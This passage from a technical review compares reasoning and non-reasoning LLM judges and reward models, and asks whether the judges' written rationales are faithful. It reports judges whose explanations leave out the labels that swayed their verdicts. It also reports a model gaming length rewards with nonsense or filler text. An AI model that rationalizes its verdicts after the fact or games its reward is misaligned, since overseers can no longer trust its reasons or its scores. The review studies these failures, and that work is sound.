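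Reasoning improved accuracy less for judges trained on more pairs. Four studies with different models can't establish a trend, and scores above 90 leave little room for improvement. But the pattern makes sense if training pairs teach a judge to recognize without reasoning what it would otherwise have to work out. Mahan and colleagues found a 16-point gap after reasoning training, much larger than the table would suggest for a trained judge, perhaps because the training data was a poor match for RewardBench.

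The gains also vary on other benchmarks. Reasoning raised the score of the model from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* by 7.9 points on RM-Bench (80.3 to 88.2) and 7.3 on JudgeBench (65.1 to 72.4). Over all three benchmarks, the model averaged 77.6 without reasoning and 84.2 with it, while the Skywork scalar model built on the same Qwen3-8B averaged 83.2. Reasoning with 20,000 training pairs therefore roughly matched a scalar model trained on 26 million. RRM's advantage over its counterpart without reasoning was smaller on PandaLM, a test of human preferences, where RRM scored 78.8 and the counterpart 76.7.

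These studies still don't isolate reasoning completely. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, both sets of scores come from one model after all its training, but the reinforcement learning stage rewarded only verdicts that followed reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) has a similar problem. It trained Qwen3 judges to compare short stories, and the judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But those judges learned by GRPO, while the others learned by imitating correct verdicts. The training method can matter a great deal. At 4 billion parameters, a reasoning judge scored 60.0 percent before training, 64.7 after imitating a larger model's rationales and 83.2 after GRPO, so neither reasoning alone nor a teacher's rationales can account for its final accuracy.

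Raychev and colleagues reduce the risk of leakage, because their own 32-billion-parameter judge produced the labels and no base model could have seen them. However, the test stories came from the same collection as the training stories, so the experiment provides little evidence about accuracy on unfamiliar data.

A lead that grows as the test moves further from the training data would be a stronger sign of better generalization. The survey by Liu and colleagues collects nine comparisons between scalar and generative verifiers that share a base model, taken from *Generative Verifiers* (including its transfer from easy to hard mathematics) and *Process Reward Models That Think*. The generative verifiers lead by an average of 4.7 points on familiar tasks and 5.4 on unfamiliar ones. Some scores were read from graphs, so the 0.7-point difference is too small to count as evidence that generative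 verifiers generalize better, though they did better on both kinds of task.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports a clearer pattern in value models, which predict a policy's eventual reward. The generative version was modestly more accurate than the scalar one on mathematics problems like those in training. Its advantage grew as the test data became less like the training data, and on harder competition problems its squared error was less than half that of the scalar model. This is the most direct evidence that reasoning helps generalization, but predicting whether a solution will succeed is a somewhat different task from judging a finished one.

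### An experiment that would settle the question

A better test would train four judges from one base model on the same pairs of responses, without a teacher model. Two would reason before giving a verdict, and two would give only a verdict. In each group, one judge would see responses one at a time and the other would see them in pairs. All four would be trained with the same reinforcement learning method, which can be used even for a judge that writes only a verdict. A conventional scalar model trained on the same pairs would be a fifth comparison.

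The test questions would need to be written after the base model's release to prevent leakage. Some would resemble the training data, while others would be harder, cover new subjects, or use responses from models with a different style. The researchers would repeat the training several times to measure chance variation, and would vary the amount of training data from perhaps 20,000 pairs to several million.

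If rationales help a judge generalize, the reasoning judges' lead should grow as the questions become less familiar, and some of it should remain no matter how much data the non-reasoning judges get. If reasoning is mainly a substitute for data, the lead should shrink toward zero as the training set grows to cover more kinds of questions. The researchers could also repeat the experiment with a base model that has never been trained to reason. If the lead disappeared, it would have come from the base model's earlier training. The failed attempt in *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that it might.

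## On which tasks does reasoning help?

An average score can hide opposite results on different tasks. On RewardBench, RRM beat its non-reasoning counterpart on reasoning questions but lost to it on difficult chat questions.

Reasoning helps when the verdict depends on several steps and the judge can carry out each one, as in checking a calculation. It adds little when the better response is obvious, and it can't supply a fact that the judge never learned. When the label records someone's taste, there may be nothing to work out, and a long analysis could mislead the judge into weighing things the annotators ignored.

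### The same judge with thinking on and off

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of reasoning differs between tasks, using Qwen3 models of three sizes. Each model judged pairs of responses from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2 with its thinking mode on and off. The prompt asked for a short explanation even with thinking off, so the experiment compares long reasoning with brief reasoning rather than with none.

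| Model size | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Tokens used, compared with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 70.0 | 78.4 | about 19 times |
| 4B | 82.0 | 86.5 | about 6 times |
| 8B | 82.2 | 87.9 | about 6 times |

Thinking improved accuracy most on mathematics and coding, where it also gained the most accuracy per extra token. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and in some cases lowered accuracy. Across three collections of preference pairs, thinking multiplied the 4-billion-parameter judge's token use by 3.4 for safety prompts, 4.7 for pairs designed to expose judges' biases, and 11.2 for a broad set of synthetic instructions.

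Because of these differences, a judge's average gain from reasoning depends heavily on the benchmark's mix of tasks. Nearly half of RewardBench's pairs are mathematics or code, compared with about a tenth of RewardBench 2's. Half of JudgeBench's pairs test knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues describe three patterns and illustrate each with a case:

- **Checking helps.** One question asks, in effect, how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of the numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the answer is 8. With thinking off, the judge preferred a response that had miscounted the contribution of 49, because its explanation was more detailed. With thinking on, the judge did the calculation and chose the correct response.
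- **Obvious cases gain nothing.** One response attributes the color of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The judge chose iron oxide in both modes.
- **An analysis can become too wide.** On a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the judge chose correctly with thinking off. With thinking on, it criticized the better response for side issues, such as not fully explaining why one tuning fork was preferable to another, and chose the wrong one.

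The medical case is weak evidence for the pattern. The judge also treated the wrong answer as correct when it reasoned at length, so it may have lacked the medical knowledge. Its correct verdict with thinking off was partly luck, because it judged three of the options to be right and chose the better response for its detail and for settling on one answer.

The proposed remedy, RACER, is a small neural network that uses numerical representations of the prompt and both responses to determine whether to turn thinking on, within a token budget. Its training gives extra weight to the examples it handles worst, so that it performs better when the mix of questions changes.

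Letting the judge decide whether to reason didn't work, because all three models chose to reason on more than 99 percent of pairs. In a test with two Llama-based judges, one that reasoned at length and one that didn't, the router RACER reached 80.9 percent accuracy with 2.9 times the compute of brief judging, while always reasoning reached 79.9 percent with 4.1 times the compute. A router can be more accurate than constant reasoning only if it predicts some of the pairs on which reasoning makes the verdict worse, so those losses aren't all due to chance. But the two Llama judges were trained differently, and some of the losses may reflect differences in what the two models learned.

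*Routing and Reasoned Evaluation with Large Language Models* also found that the best judge varies by task. Some models were stronger on structured problems, while others were more efficient or better suited to writing and roleplay. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* proposes calling a reasoning judge whenever a scalar reward model is uncertain, regardless of the kind of task.

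### How many of the pairs need reasoning?

*JudgeLRM* tries to measure the effect of task type directly. Its developers asked GPT-4 to rate from 1 to 10 how much reasoning it took to compare each pair of responses in PandaLM, and counted comparisons rated 5 or more as needing reasoning. These classifications agreed well with the developers' own labels on 100 examples (a kappa of 0.82).

The table compares the F1 scores of two judges built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct across the five categories in PandaLM. One was trained by imitation and gives its scores before explaining them. The other, JudgeLRM-7B, reasons before scoring and was trained using GRPO, with a reward for choosing the right winner and a smaller one for scores close to the reference scores.

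| Category | Pairs | Share needing reasoning | Imitation judge | JudgeLRM-7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office productivity | 105 | 6.7% | 74.9 | 74.9 | 0.0 |
| Social and professional networking | 104 | 11.5% | 58.4 | 60.2 | +1.7 |
| Search and information | 108 | 18.5% | 58.1 | 60.4 | +2.3 |
| Everyday tasks | 190 | 24.2% | 60.8 | 65.0 | +4.3 |
| Entertainment and media | 195 | 28.7% | 62.5 | 67.0 | +4.5 |

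The difference in F1 rises almost linearly with the share of pairs that need reasoning, by about 2 points for every 10 percentage points. This fits the idea that reasoning helps where there is something to work out, but the evidence is limited. There are only five categories, and a 4-point difference on 190 pairs amounts to about eight pairs. The judges also differ in their training method, so reinforcement learning could explain part of the gain.

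GPT-4's ratings are doubtful too. In one pair, the responses solve the equation $x^3 - 4x^2 + 6x - 24 = 0$ with $x = 2$ and $x = 0$. GPT-4 rated the comparison 3 out of 10, classing it as one that needs no reasoning, on the grounds that a quick substitution would confirm that 2 is correct. It didn't check this, and substituting 2 gives −20. The only real solution is 4, and all three human annotators called the pair a tie.

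Even when a task needs reasoning, longer rationales may not help. JudgeLRM tested a small bonus for rationales longer than 120 tokens, and F1 on PandaLM fell from 75.1 to 71.3.

### Breadth and depth

Judges can also differ in how they reason. *Beyond Length Scaling* (March 2026) distinguishes *breadth* (considering many criteria) from *depth* (checking a few points carefully). Its judge, Mix-GRM, learns both.

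Mix-GRM used a language model to turn ordinary rationales into training examples. The model first broke the rationales into units, each with a criterion, a judgment and a small verdict. For breadth, it merged units from several rationales about the same pair and dropped duplicates and rare criteria. For depth, it solved the problem itself, kept about three criteria at most, and rewrote the judgments in light of its solution. Mix-GRM then trained Qwen3-8B-Base to imitate 9,000 examples, using breadth for preference questions and depth for questions with a correct answer. A second stage of training used GRPO on 21,000 pairs and rewarded only the final verdict.

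Two cases show how each kind of judge can fail. In the first, a user asked in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan. One response was detailed but in English, and the other was in Japanese. The breadth judge listed language among its criteria and chose the Japanese response, while the depth judge concentrated on the historical content and chose the English one. In the second, a chemistry question, the depth judge worked out which reaction would occur and chose the correct response. The breadth judge preferred the wrong response because it discussed every option.

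The table gives average accuracy over the preference and correctness questions in five benchmarks. The other judges in the comparison were trained on ordinary rationales, on breadth alone, or on depth alone.

| Rationales | Preference, after imitation | Correctness, after imitation | Preference, after GRPO | Correctness, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth only | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
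| Depth only | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After imitation, the breadth judge does better on preference questions and the depth judge on correctness questions, as the team expected. After GRPO, the depth judge catches up on preference, but the breadth judge is still 6 points behind on correctness. Depth is therefore the better choice for a developer who can train only one kind.

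The depth judge tied on preference largely because it led by 5.5 points on RM-Bench. It trailed on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RMB. Many of RM-Bench's chat pairs differ by a small factual error, as in the example about Schrödinger's cat, so the depth judge may have won there because these "preference" questions have a correct answer.

The breadth judge's rationales were longer than the depth judge's, averaging 824 tokens to 702, so length can't explain why depth did better on correctness. GRPO also made the mixed judge better at choosing between breadth and depth. Its rationales matched the kind of task 73 percent of the time after imitation and 95 percent after GRPO, although the reward depended only on the verdict. The comparison shows which kind of reasoning works better, but every judge in it writes a rationale, so it doesn't show whether a direct verdict would have done as well on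 preference questions.

### Judging by a subjective rubric

Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, tested tasks with less objective answers. They used data from Netflix's recommendation system, where human annotators had applied internal guidelines to answer four yes-or-no questions:

1. Does a user's query violate the sensitivity guidelines?
2. Does a generated response comply with them?
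3. Does a response's text address the query well?
4. Does the title it recommends address the query?

The table gives each model's agreement with the annotators, without and with reasoning. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", on a scale from 0 to 1. The frontier model is a proprietary general-purpose model that the paper doesn't name.

| Task | Frontier model | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
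|---|---|---|---|
| Query sensitivity | 0.901 → 0.887 | 0.707 → 0.724 | 0.748 → 0.805 |
| Response sensitivity | 0.622 → 0.619 | 0.555 → 0.646 | 0.561 → 0.520 |
| Text quality | 0.892 → 0.876 | 0.402 → 0.465 | 0.458 → 0.512 |
| Title quality | 0.513 → 0.520 | 0.505 → 0.518 | 0.544 → 0.539 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that reasoning frequently makes such judgments worse. It made them worse in five of these twelve comparisons, mostly by small amounts, and better in the other seven. Their conclusion fits the frontier model better than the small ones, and two other results support it. With a majority vote over eight samples, the frontier model scored 0.690 on response sensitivity without reasoning and 0.574 with it. A proprietary reasoning model also did worse at high effort than at low effort on three of the four tasks. On JudgeBench, where the questions have correct answers, Tan and colleagues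 found that o3-mini's accuracy rose from 70.6 percent at low effort to 80.9 percent at high effort.

### Reasoning collapse and the length reward

Dong's team then trained the two small models with GRPO, rewarding only the correct label. Mistral improved on all four tasks, but Qwen got worse on three. On query sensitivity, Qwen fell from 0.805 to 0.749, and its average output shrank from about 300 tokens to 170. Two variants of GRPO produced the same pattern. The team calls this *reasoning collapse* and explains that the model learns to stop analyzing because a quick guess earns at least as much reward as a long analysis.

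This explains the shorter rationales, but not why a model rewarded for correct labels would get worse at producing them. One possible cause is that GRPO rewarded plain accuracy, while the test used macro-F1, which gives the rarer label as much weight as the common one. If 90 percent of queries were harmless, a judge that labeled every query harmless would be 90 percent accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.47. The query sensitivity labels do seem to be unbalanced, since the best Qwen judge had an accuracy of 90.6 percent but a macro-F1 of 0.851.

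Dong and colleagues describe their remedy as a length penalty, but it works as a bonus with a limit. For a rationale of $L$ tokens, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.0002\,L & \text{if the label is correct and } L < 1000 \\ 1 & \text{if the label is correct and } L \geq 1000 \\ 0 & \text{if the label is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer earns 1.034 after 170 tokens and 1.196 after 980 tokens. This small difference has a large effect when all the sampled answers in a group are correct, because only length then distinguishes the answers, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference.

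Two simpler rewards failed. One gave longer text a higher reward whether or not the label was correct, and Qwen wrote nonsense up to the limit of 8,192 tokens while its score on query sensitivity fell to 0.210. The other penalized any text shorter than the target, and Qwen wrote about 990 tokens of coherent filler and scored 0.760. The final version produced rationales of about the same length but scored 0.851 and raised title quality to 0.572, so length alone can't explain the improvement. The published results don't include a Qwen judge trained with GRPO to answer directly, so they can't show that the longer reasoning was worth keeping.

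### Is it the wrong kind of reasoning?

Dong's team doesn't think these results count against reasoning in general. They argue that Qwen and the proprietary models learned to reason mainly on mathematics and code, and apply the same analytical style to questions that need a different approach. In their view, Mistral, which is weaker at mathematics, lacks this habit and so benefits from reasoning on every task.

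Mix-GRM's results after imitation support this reply. Depth, the style closest to solving a mathematics problem, lowered accuracy on preference questions from 68.2 to 65.9, while breadth raised it to 69.3. But the depth judge caught up after GRPO, which suggests that the style itself wasn't the problem. The Mistral results are also weak support, because Mistral differs from Qwen in many ways besides mathematics. It started lower on all four tasks, which left it more room to improve.

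To test the reply, the team asked the frontier model to reason as each of 1,500 personas from a public roleplay dataset. On one of the sensitivity tasks, macro-F1 ranged from 0.416 with the worst persona to 0.792 with the best. The team infers that much of the apparent error comes from a mismatch in reasoning style. But a persona changes more than reasoning style. A strict person will call more queries sensitive than an easygoing one, even if both reason the same way. The best persona will also look better than it is, because the team used the same labels to select it and to score it. On title quality, most personas scored around 0.45, below the model's 0.513 with no persona and no reasoning.

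The reply is therefore plausible but largely untested. A proper test would compare a judge trained in a suitable style of reasoning with one trained on the same subjective labels to answer directly. The closest comparison is on difficult chat, where RRM did worse than its direct counterpart. But RRM started from models that had imitated R1's reasoning, so we would expect that result if the reply were correct. The same doubt applies to judges of creative writing and images, where taste also matters. For now, the case for reasoning is strong in mathematics and code. A developer with a subjective rubric should try a direct verdict first, since it takes less compute and may agree with people just as well.

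## Do the written reasons explain the verdict?

A written rationale lets people check a judge's reasons as well as its verdict. But a reason can be good in at least three senses. Suppose a judge prefers the response that links Schrödinger's cat to superposition, and writes that the other response names the wrong concept. The reason *matches human reasons* if people with the same preference would also give it. It is *true of the responses* if the other response does name the wrong concept. It is *causally faithful* if the wrong concept led the judge to its verdict, rather than something else such as the order of the responses.

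A reason can be true, match the reasons people give, or be what caused the verdict, and any of these can hold without the others. A true remark about layout may be one that no person would care about. A judge can also pick a response for its length and then justify the choice with a true reason that people would also give. Pan and colleagues call reasoning "faithful" only if the stated steps correspond to the computation that produced the answer. They point out that a model reading only the text can't distinguish such reasoning from a justification made up afterward. Most studies of judges' rationales compare texts, so they measure a match with human reasons or, at best, truth, even when their conclusions are about causes.

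### Matching the reasons people give

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how well judges' reasons match people's. The team, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, started from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific points, and the team kept examples with three to seven points. Each judge listed five reasons, most important first, and then gave its verdict. Another model scored how well each of the judge's reasons matched each human point, from 0 to 1. If $s_{ij}$ is the score for human point $i$ and judge's reason $j$, the total for one example comes from the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$:

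$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} s_{ij}$$

*Rationale consistency* is the share of human points recovered, averaged over $N$ examples, where $|R_h^{(k)}|$ is the number of human points in example $k$:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}$$

The one-to-one rule keeps a vague reason from counting several times. If annotators made four points and the judge wrote only that a response "ignores the instructions", that reason could match at most one point, and the judge would score at most 0.25.

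In one example, a user asks for ads for Tips, a game to play in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". Response A contains four ads with hashtags and never names the product. Response B contains three short ads that name it, under a heading that describes them as under 100 characters. The annotators preferred B and made four points: A omits the name, A uses hashtags, A exceeds 100 characters, and B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 chose B and found every point except the hashtags, scoring 3/4. The smaller o3-mini also chose B but scored 0/4, because its reasons were that B's heading mentions the limit, B uses emoji, and B labels each option clearly.

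o3-mini's reasons are shallow, but they aren't all false, since B's heading does mention the limit. The human list is also open to dispute. Three of A's four ads exceed 100 characters, but only if the hashtags count, and the whole response is about 65 words long, so it meets the limit if the user meant words. A judge that read the request that way would lose a point for a defensible interpretation.

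Across 19 models, the best rationale consistency score was only about 0.4. o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash differed in the same way. The measure seems reliable, because two very different matching models gave nearly identical scores, and the judges ranked in mostly the same order on a separate set of creative writing.

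The meaning of a score of 0.4 is less clear. It would help to know how many of one annotator's points a second annotator would also list. The measure also counts only the human points a judge recovers, so it penalizes false reasons no more than true ones that the annotators left out. *EnGRICH* (2026), a later project on human critiques, extracts every claim from a judge's critique, including vague praise and unsupported assertions, which makes it possible to penalize padding.

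Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model pretending to share its developers' goals. Nothing here suggests that o3-mini was pretending. It may have chosen B because of B's heading, in which case the reasons it gave were poor but did explain its verdict.

### What outcome-only training does to the reasons

The same team then used GRPO to train one judge on outcomes only and another with the outcome reward multiplied by a second reward for its reasons:

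$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times R_{\text{rationale}}$$

The rationale reward is average precision. At each matching reason, it takes the fraction of reasons listed so far that match, then adds these fractions and divides by the number of points the human annotators made. Suppose the annotators made four points and the judge lists three reasons, of which only the last fails to match. The reward is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If the unmatched reason comes first, the reward falls to (1/2 + 2/3)/4 = 0.29, so the judge gains by putting its best reasons first. Because the two rewards are multiplied, a correct verdict with no matching reasons gets a reward of zero.

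| Training | Consistency on HelpSteer3 | Consistency on creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Correct verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Outcome-only training made the judge's reasons less like people's. The combined reward raised consistency a lot on HelpSteer3, but on creative writing consistency ended up only slightly above the untrained level, so much of what the judge learned didn't transfer.

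The style of the reasons changed too. The share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent under outcome-only training, and fell to almost zero with the combined reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that the outcome-only judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. But a judge that weighed both responses and wrote only about the better one would produce the same text. When the team rewarded the reasons alone, the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted them, so good reasons don't guarantee a verdict that follows from them.

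The combined reward raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter judge from 84.9 to 87.1 percent on RM-Bench and from 75.7 to 82.0 percent on JudgeBench. The paper calls these results state of the art, but its comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, whose Llama version scores higher on RM-Bench and slightly lower on JudgeBench without writing reasons. Part of the gain may also come from richer labels, since several expert points give a judge much more information about a pair than a single preference does.

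*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether the reasons are true. Its judge, STEP-GRM, lists criteria, decides which response is better on each one (or calls a tie), and then gives an overall verdict. The risk is that the judge will pick a winner first and then award it every criterion.

To prevent this, the team trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model, the *probe*, to compare two responses on a single criterion. The probe sees the prompt, the responses and that criterion, but not the judge's other criteria or its verdicts. Its weights stay frozen while the judge trains, so the two can't adapt to each other. The judge earns a reward for the share of its criterion verdicts that agree with the probe's:

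$$R_{\text{crit}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\ell_i = \ell_i^{p}]$$

Here $m$ is the number of criteria, $\ell_i$ is the judge's verdict on criterion $i$, and $\ell_i^p$ is the probe's. If the judge awards all four criteria to A while the probe's verdicts are A, A, B and a tie, the judge earns 0.5. It earns another 1 if its overall verdict is correct, plus a small reward for following the format.

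The team also used reference rubrics during training. The judge processes its own evaluation again with a good rubric in the prompt, and training reinforces the tokens that the rubric makes more likely. After training, the judge runs without the probe or the rubrics.

The table shows results on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs. Process consistency measures how closely the judge's criteria match those in the annotators' feedback. Local accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on the criteria that matched.

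| Training | Verdict accuracy | Process consistency | Local accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Plus reinforcement learning on verdicts only | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| STEP-GRM without reference rubrics | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| STEP-GRM | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Outcome-only training improved the verdicts but made the reasons worse on both measures. The probe mainly improved local accuracy, and the reference rubrics mainly improved the choice of criteria. Local accuracy is a fair measure of whether the reasons are true, although a language model derived the reference verdicts from annotators' comments.

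Chen and colleagues describe the decline under outcome-only training as "post-hoc rationalization", which implies that the stated reasons didn't cause the verdict. False reasons don't prove this. If a judge wrongly decides that A is more accurate and prefers A for that reason, the false reason did cause the verdict. The practical benefit of better reasons was also modest here. A 4-billion-parameter STEP-GRM averaged 79.7 on RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 78.3 with outcome-only training.

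### Human critiques as a training signal

In January 2026, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed critique. On HelpSteer3, the rate was 26 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. On mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare. *R-Align* (2026) found a similar problem by checking rationales against reference rationales. Even after training designed to fix this, an 8-billion-parameter judge failed the check on 22 to 35 percent of its correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark.

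In one example from the January paper, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The judge prefers the first for its structure and wrongly calls both factually correct. The human critic also prefers the first, but because the second is historically inaccurate, for instance in blaming the revolution mainly on a weak king.

A critique is generally called "flawed" here if it shares too few of its main points with the human critique. The team compared this measure with alternatives on 49 critiques labeled by hand. When asked directly whether a critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the labels 73 percent of the time and GPT-5 mini only 49 percent. When the models instead compared the critique's main points with those of the human critique, agreement rose to 92 and 86 percent, respectively. The sample is small, but the results fit the earlier evidence that judges do much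 better with a reference.

The team used this comparison as a training reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda \, R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

$R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the critique's F1 overlap with the human critique exceeds 0.5, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. A correct guess with a poor critique still receives a reward of 1, whereas the Qwen team's product reward would give it little or nothing.

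Most preference data has no human critiques. Giving the bonus only on pairs with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus, probably because the judge then received inconsistent rewards. The team therefore trained a scalar model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the judge's critique, and kept updating it as the judge's writing changed. On held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, this worked about as well as having human critiques for all the training data.

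The paper reports that the process reward raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average over seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 64.8. But the seven scores listed for the full method average 63.4, so the gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2.

Another experiment gives better evidence about the critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote selected responses, with instructions to make only the changes a judge's critiques called for. On the programming benchmark HumanEval+, the rewritten answers scored 87.2 percent with critiques from the new judge and 82.3 percent with critiques from an outcome-only judge. On mathematics, the scores were 68.4 and 67.0. Critiques of nonexistent errors do little to improve an answer, so the new judge's critiques were probably true more often, though they could still have had nothing to do with its verdicts.

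### Tests that change irrelevant labels

Finding out what causes a verdict requires changing something and seeing whether the verdict changes. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of answers, for example dating one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels. They tested six judges, mostly older models, on 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative writing.

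On creative writing, swapping the dates changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first response by 71 percentage points, yet none of its explanations mentioned the dates. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 16 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57 percent of its explanations for factual answers but only 5 percent for creative writing, although its choices shifted by about 30 points in both. An earlier version of the experiment, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found no mentions. These results are direct evidence that the stated reasons can omit a cause of the verdict.

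Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran a similar test on five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, each judge compared two summaries that said the same thing in different words. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software. In some conditions, the researchers swapped the labels, replaced them with meaningless badges, or hid them. In another, they showed the judge swapped labels, recorded its verdict, and then revealed the true labels. The judges then changed their verdicts 76 to 85 percent of the time, although the summaries stayed the same.

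The judges also rewrote their explanations when the labels changed but their verdicts didn't. The paper reports an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the old and new explanations, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under its formula, $(1 - \cos)/2$, that would require a cosine similarity of about −0.5 to −0.6, which is implausible for two explanations of the same comparison. The figures may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount.

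The proposed remedy, *Proof-Before-Preference*, has the judge first write notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supported by quotations. The judge can't revise these notes and must score the summaries from them alone. This cut the rate of reversals to between 5 and 22 percent when the labels were revealed. Asking judges to use the same criteria without locking their notes barely helped. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, judges given the unlocked criteria treated the padding as a merit in 48 to 70 percent of explanations, compared with 30 to 55 percent for the plain judges.

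The standard prompts in both studies put the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't have caused the verdict. The results are therefore weaker evidence about reasoning reward models, which write their reasons first, so those reasons can influence the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues also consider resistance to irrelevant labels necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

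### Tests that edit the reasons

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) edited the written reasons to see whether the verdict changed. In their tasks, a fixed rule turns a written structure into a decision. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item of a rubric true or false and adding up the points. Suppose it marks two items true, worth 3 and 2 points, and gives a grade of 5. The researchers change the second item to false and ask for the grade again. A model that relies on the rubric will now answer 3.

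The paper's main measure requires the decision to match the structure both before and after the edit. On three of the four tasks, this measure averages 18 to 23 points below the match rate before the edit. But requiring two successes lowers any imperfect score, so comparing the match rates before and after the edit is more informative. The table shows both rates for the three largest models.

| Task | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-235B |
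|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 85% → 86% | 70% → 77% | 83% → 83% |
| Checking a claim against a table | 57% → 71% | 47% → 64% | 66% → 77% |
| Checking a claim with sub-questions | 85% → 60% | 81% → 74% | 45% → 12% |
| Predicting a program's output | 66% → 27% | 60% → 47% | 74% → 17% |

In chemistry grading, the task most like a rubric judge's, these models followed the edited rubric as often as their own. They mostly ignored edited program traces, probably because they could work out the output from the program itself. Ignoring an edit can be right, since a good judge should reject an error planted in its written reasoning. The results suggest that written reasons control a decision mainly when the model has no easier way to reach it. These were general models with their built-in reasoning turned off, so trained reasoning judges may behave differently.

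The mismatch largely disappeared when an external program computed the decision from the structure. For a judge that writes a rubric, a program could likewise add up the verdicts on each criterion instead of the judge giving an overall verdict. The criterion verdicts would then determine the result, though the judge's existing preference for one response could still skew them.

Two other studies found that judges often depart from written criteria or evidence. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of a supplied criterion on 1,000 health conversations. The verdict should have reversed every time, but did so for only 17 percent of responses written by Gemma and 32 percent of those written by Llama. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had judges list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. When they gave a one-sided verdict on a claim whose evidence conflicted,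 their lists usually contained evidence for the other side. The lists of two open-weight judges did so less often, in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 such cases.

### Better verdicts without better explanations

A rationale can improve a verdict without explaining it. Writing gives a model more computation, and the useful part may be an intermediate calculation rather than the reasons it gives at the end. When Somov and colleagues had models write a query before checking a claim against a table, average accuracy rose from 41 to 49 percent, but only about 22 percent of decisions matched the query both before and after an edit. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that outcome-only reinforcement learning can make general models more accurate without making their answers depend more on their reasoning. In LatentRM, the scorer often corrected the ranking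 given by the writer's own scores.

A judge's internal state can also contain information that the judge doesn't write down. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal states of 50 judges. On average, the classifiers were 12 points more accurate than the judges' stated verdicts, and they did better on all eight benchmarks. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) could often predict a general model's answer from its internal state before the model wrote any reasoning. Pushing that state toward a wrong answer changed the answer, and the model sometimes invented false premises to support it.

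Rationales do affect verdicts. A judge that reads the same pair several times often reaches different verdicts, and since the weights and the input are identical each time, the difference must come from the sampled text. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) also found judges that began with one response's letter and chose the other after reasoning, though on at most 5.5 percent of pairs. But these results don't show that the stated reasons determine the verdict. An early phrase might commit the judge to a verdict, and the reasons that follow might merely justify it.

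How much this matters depends on the use. For best-of-N selection, only the verdict matters. A writer who wants feedback needs reasons that are true, whether or not they caused the verdict. Someone checking a judge for bias needs rationales that reflect what caused the verdict, and the label experiments show how badly this check can fail.

### What would show that a reason mattered

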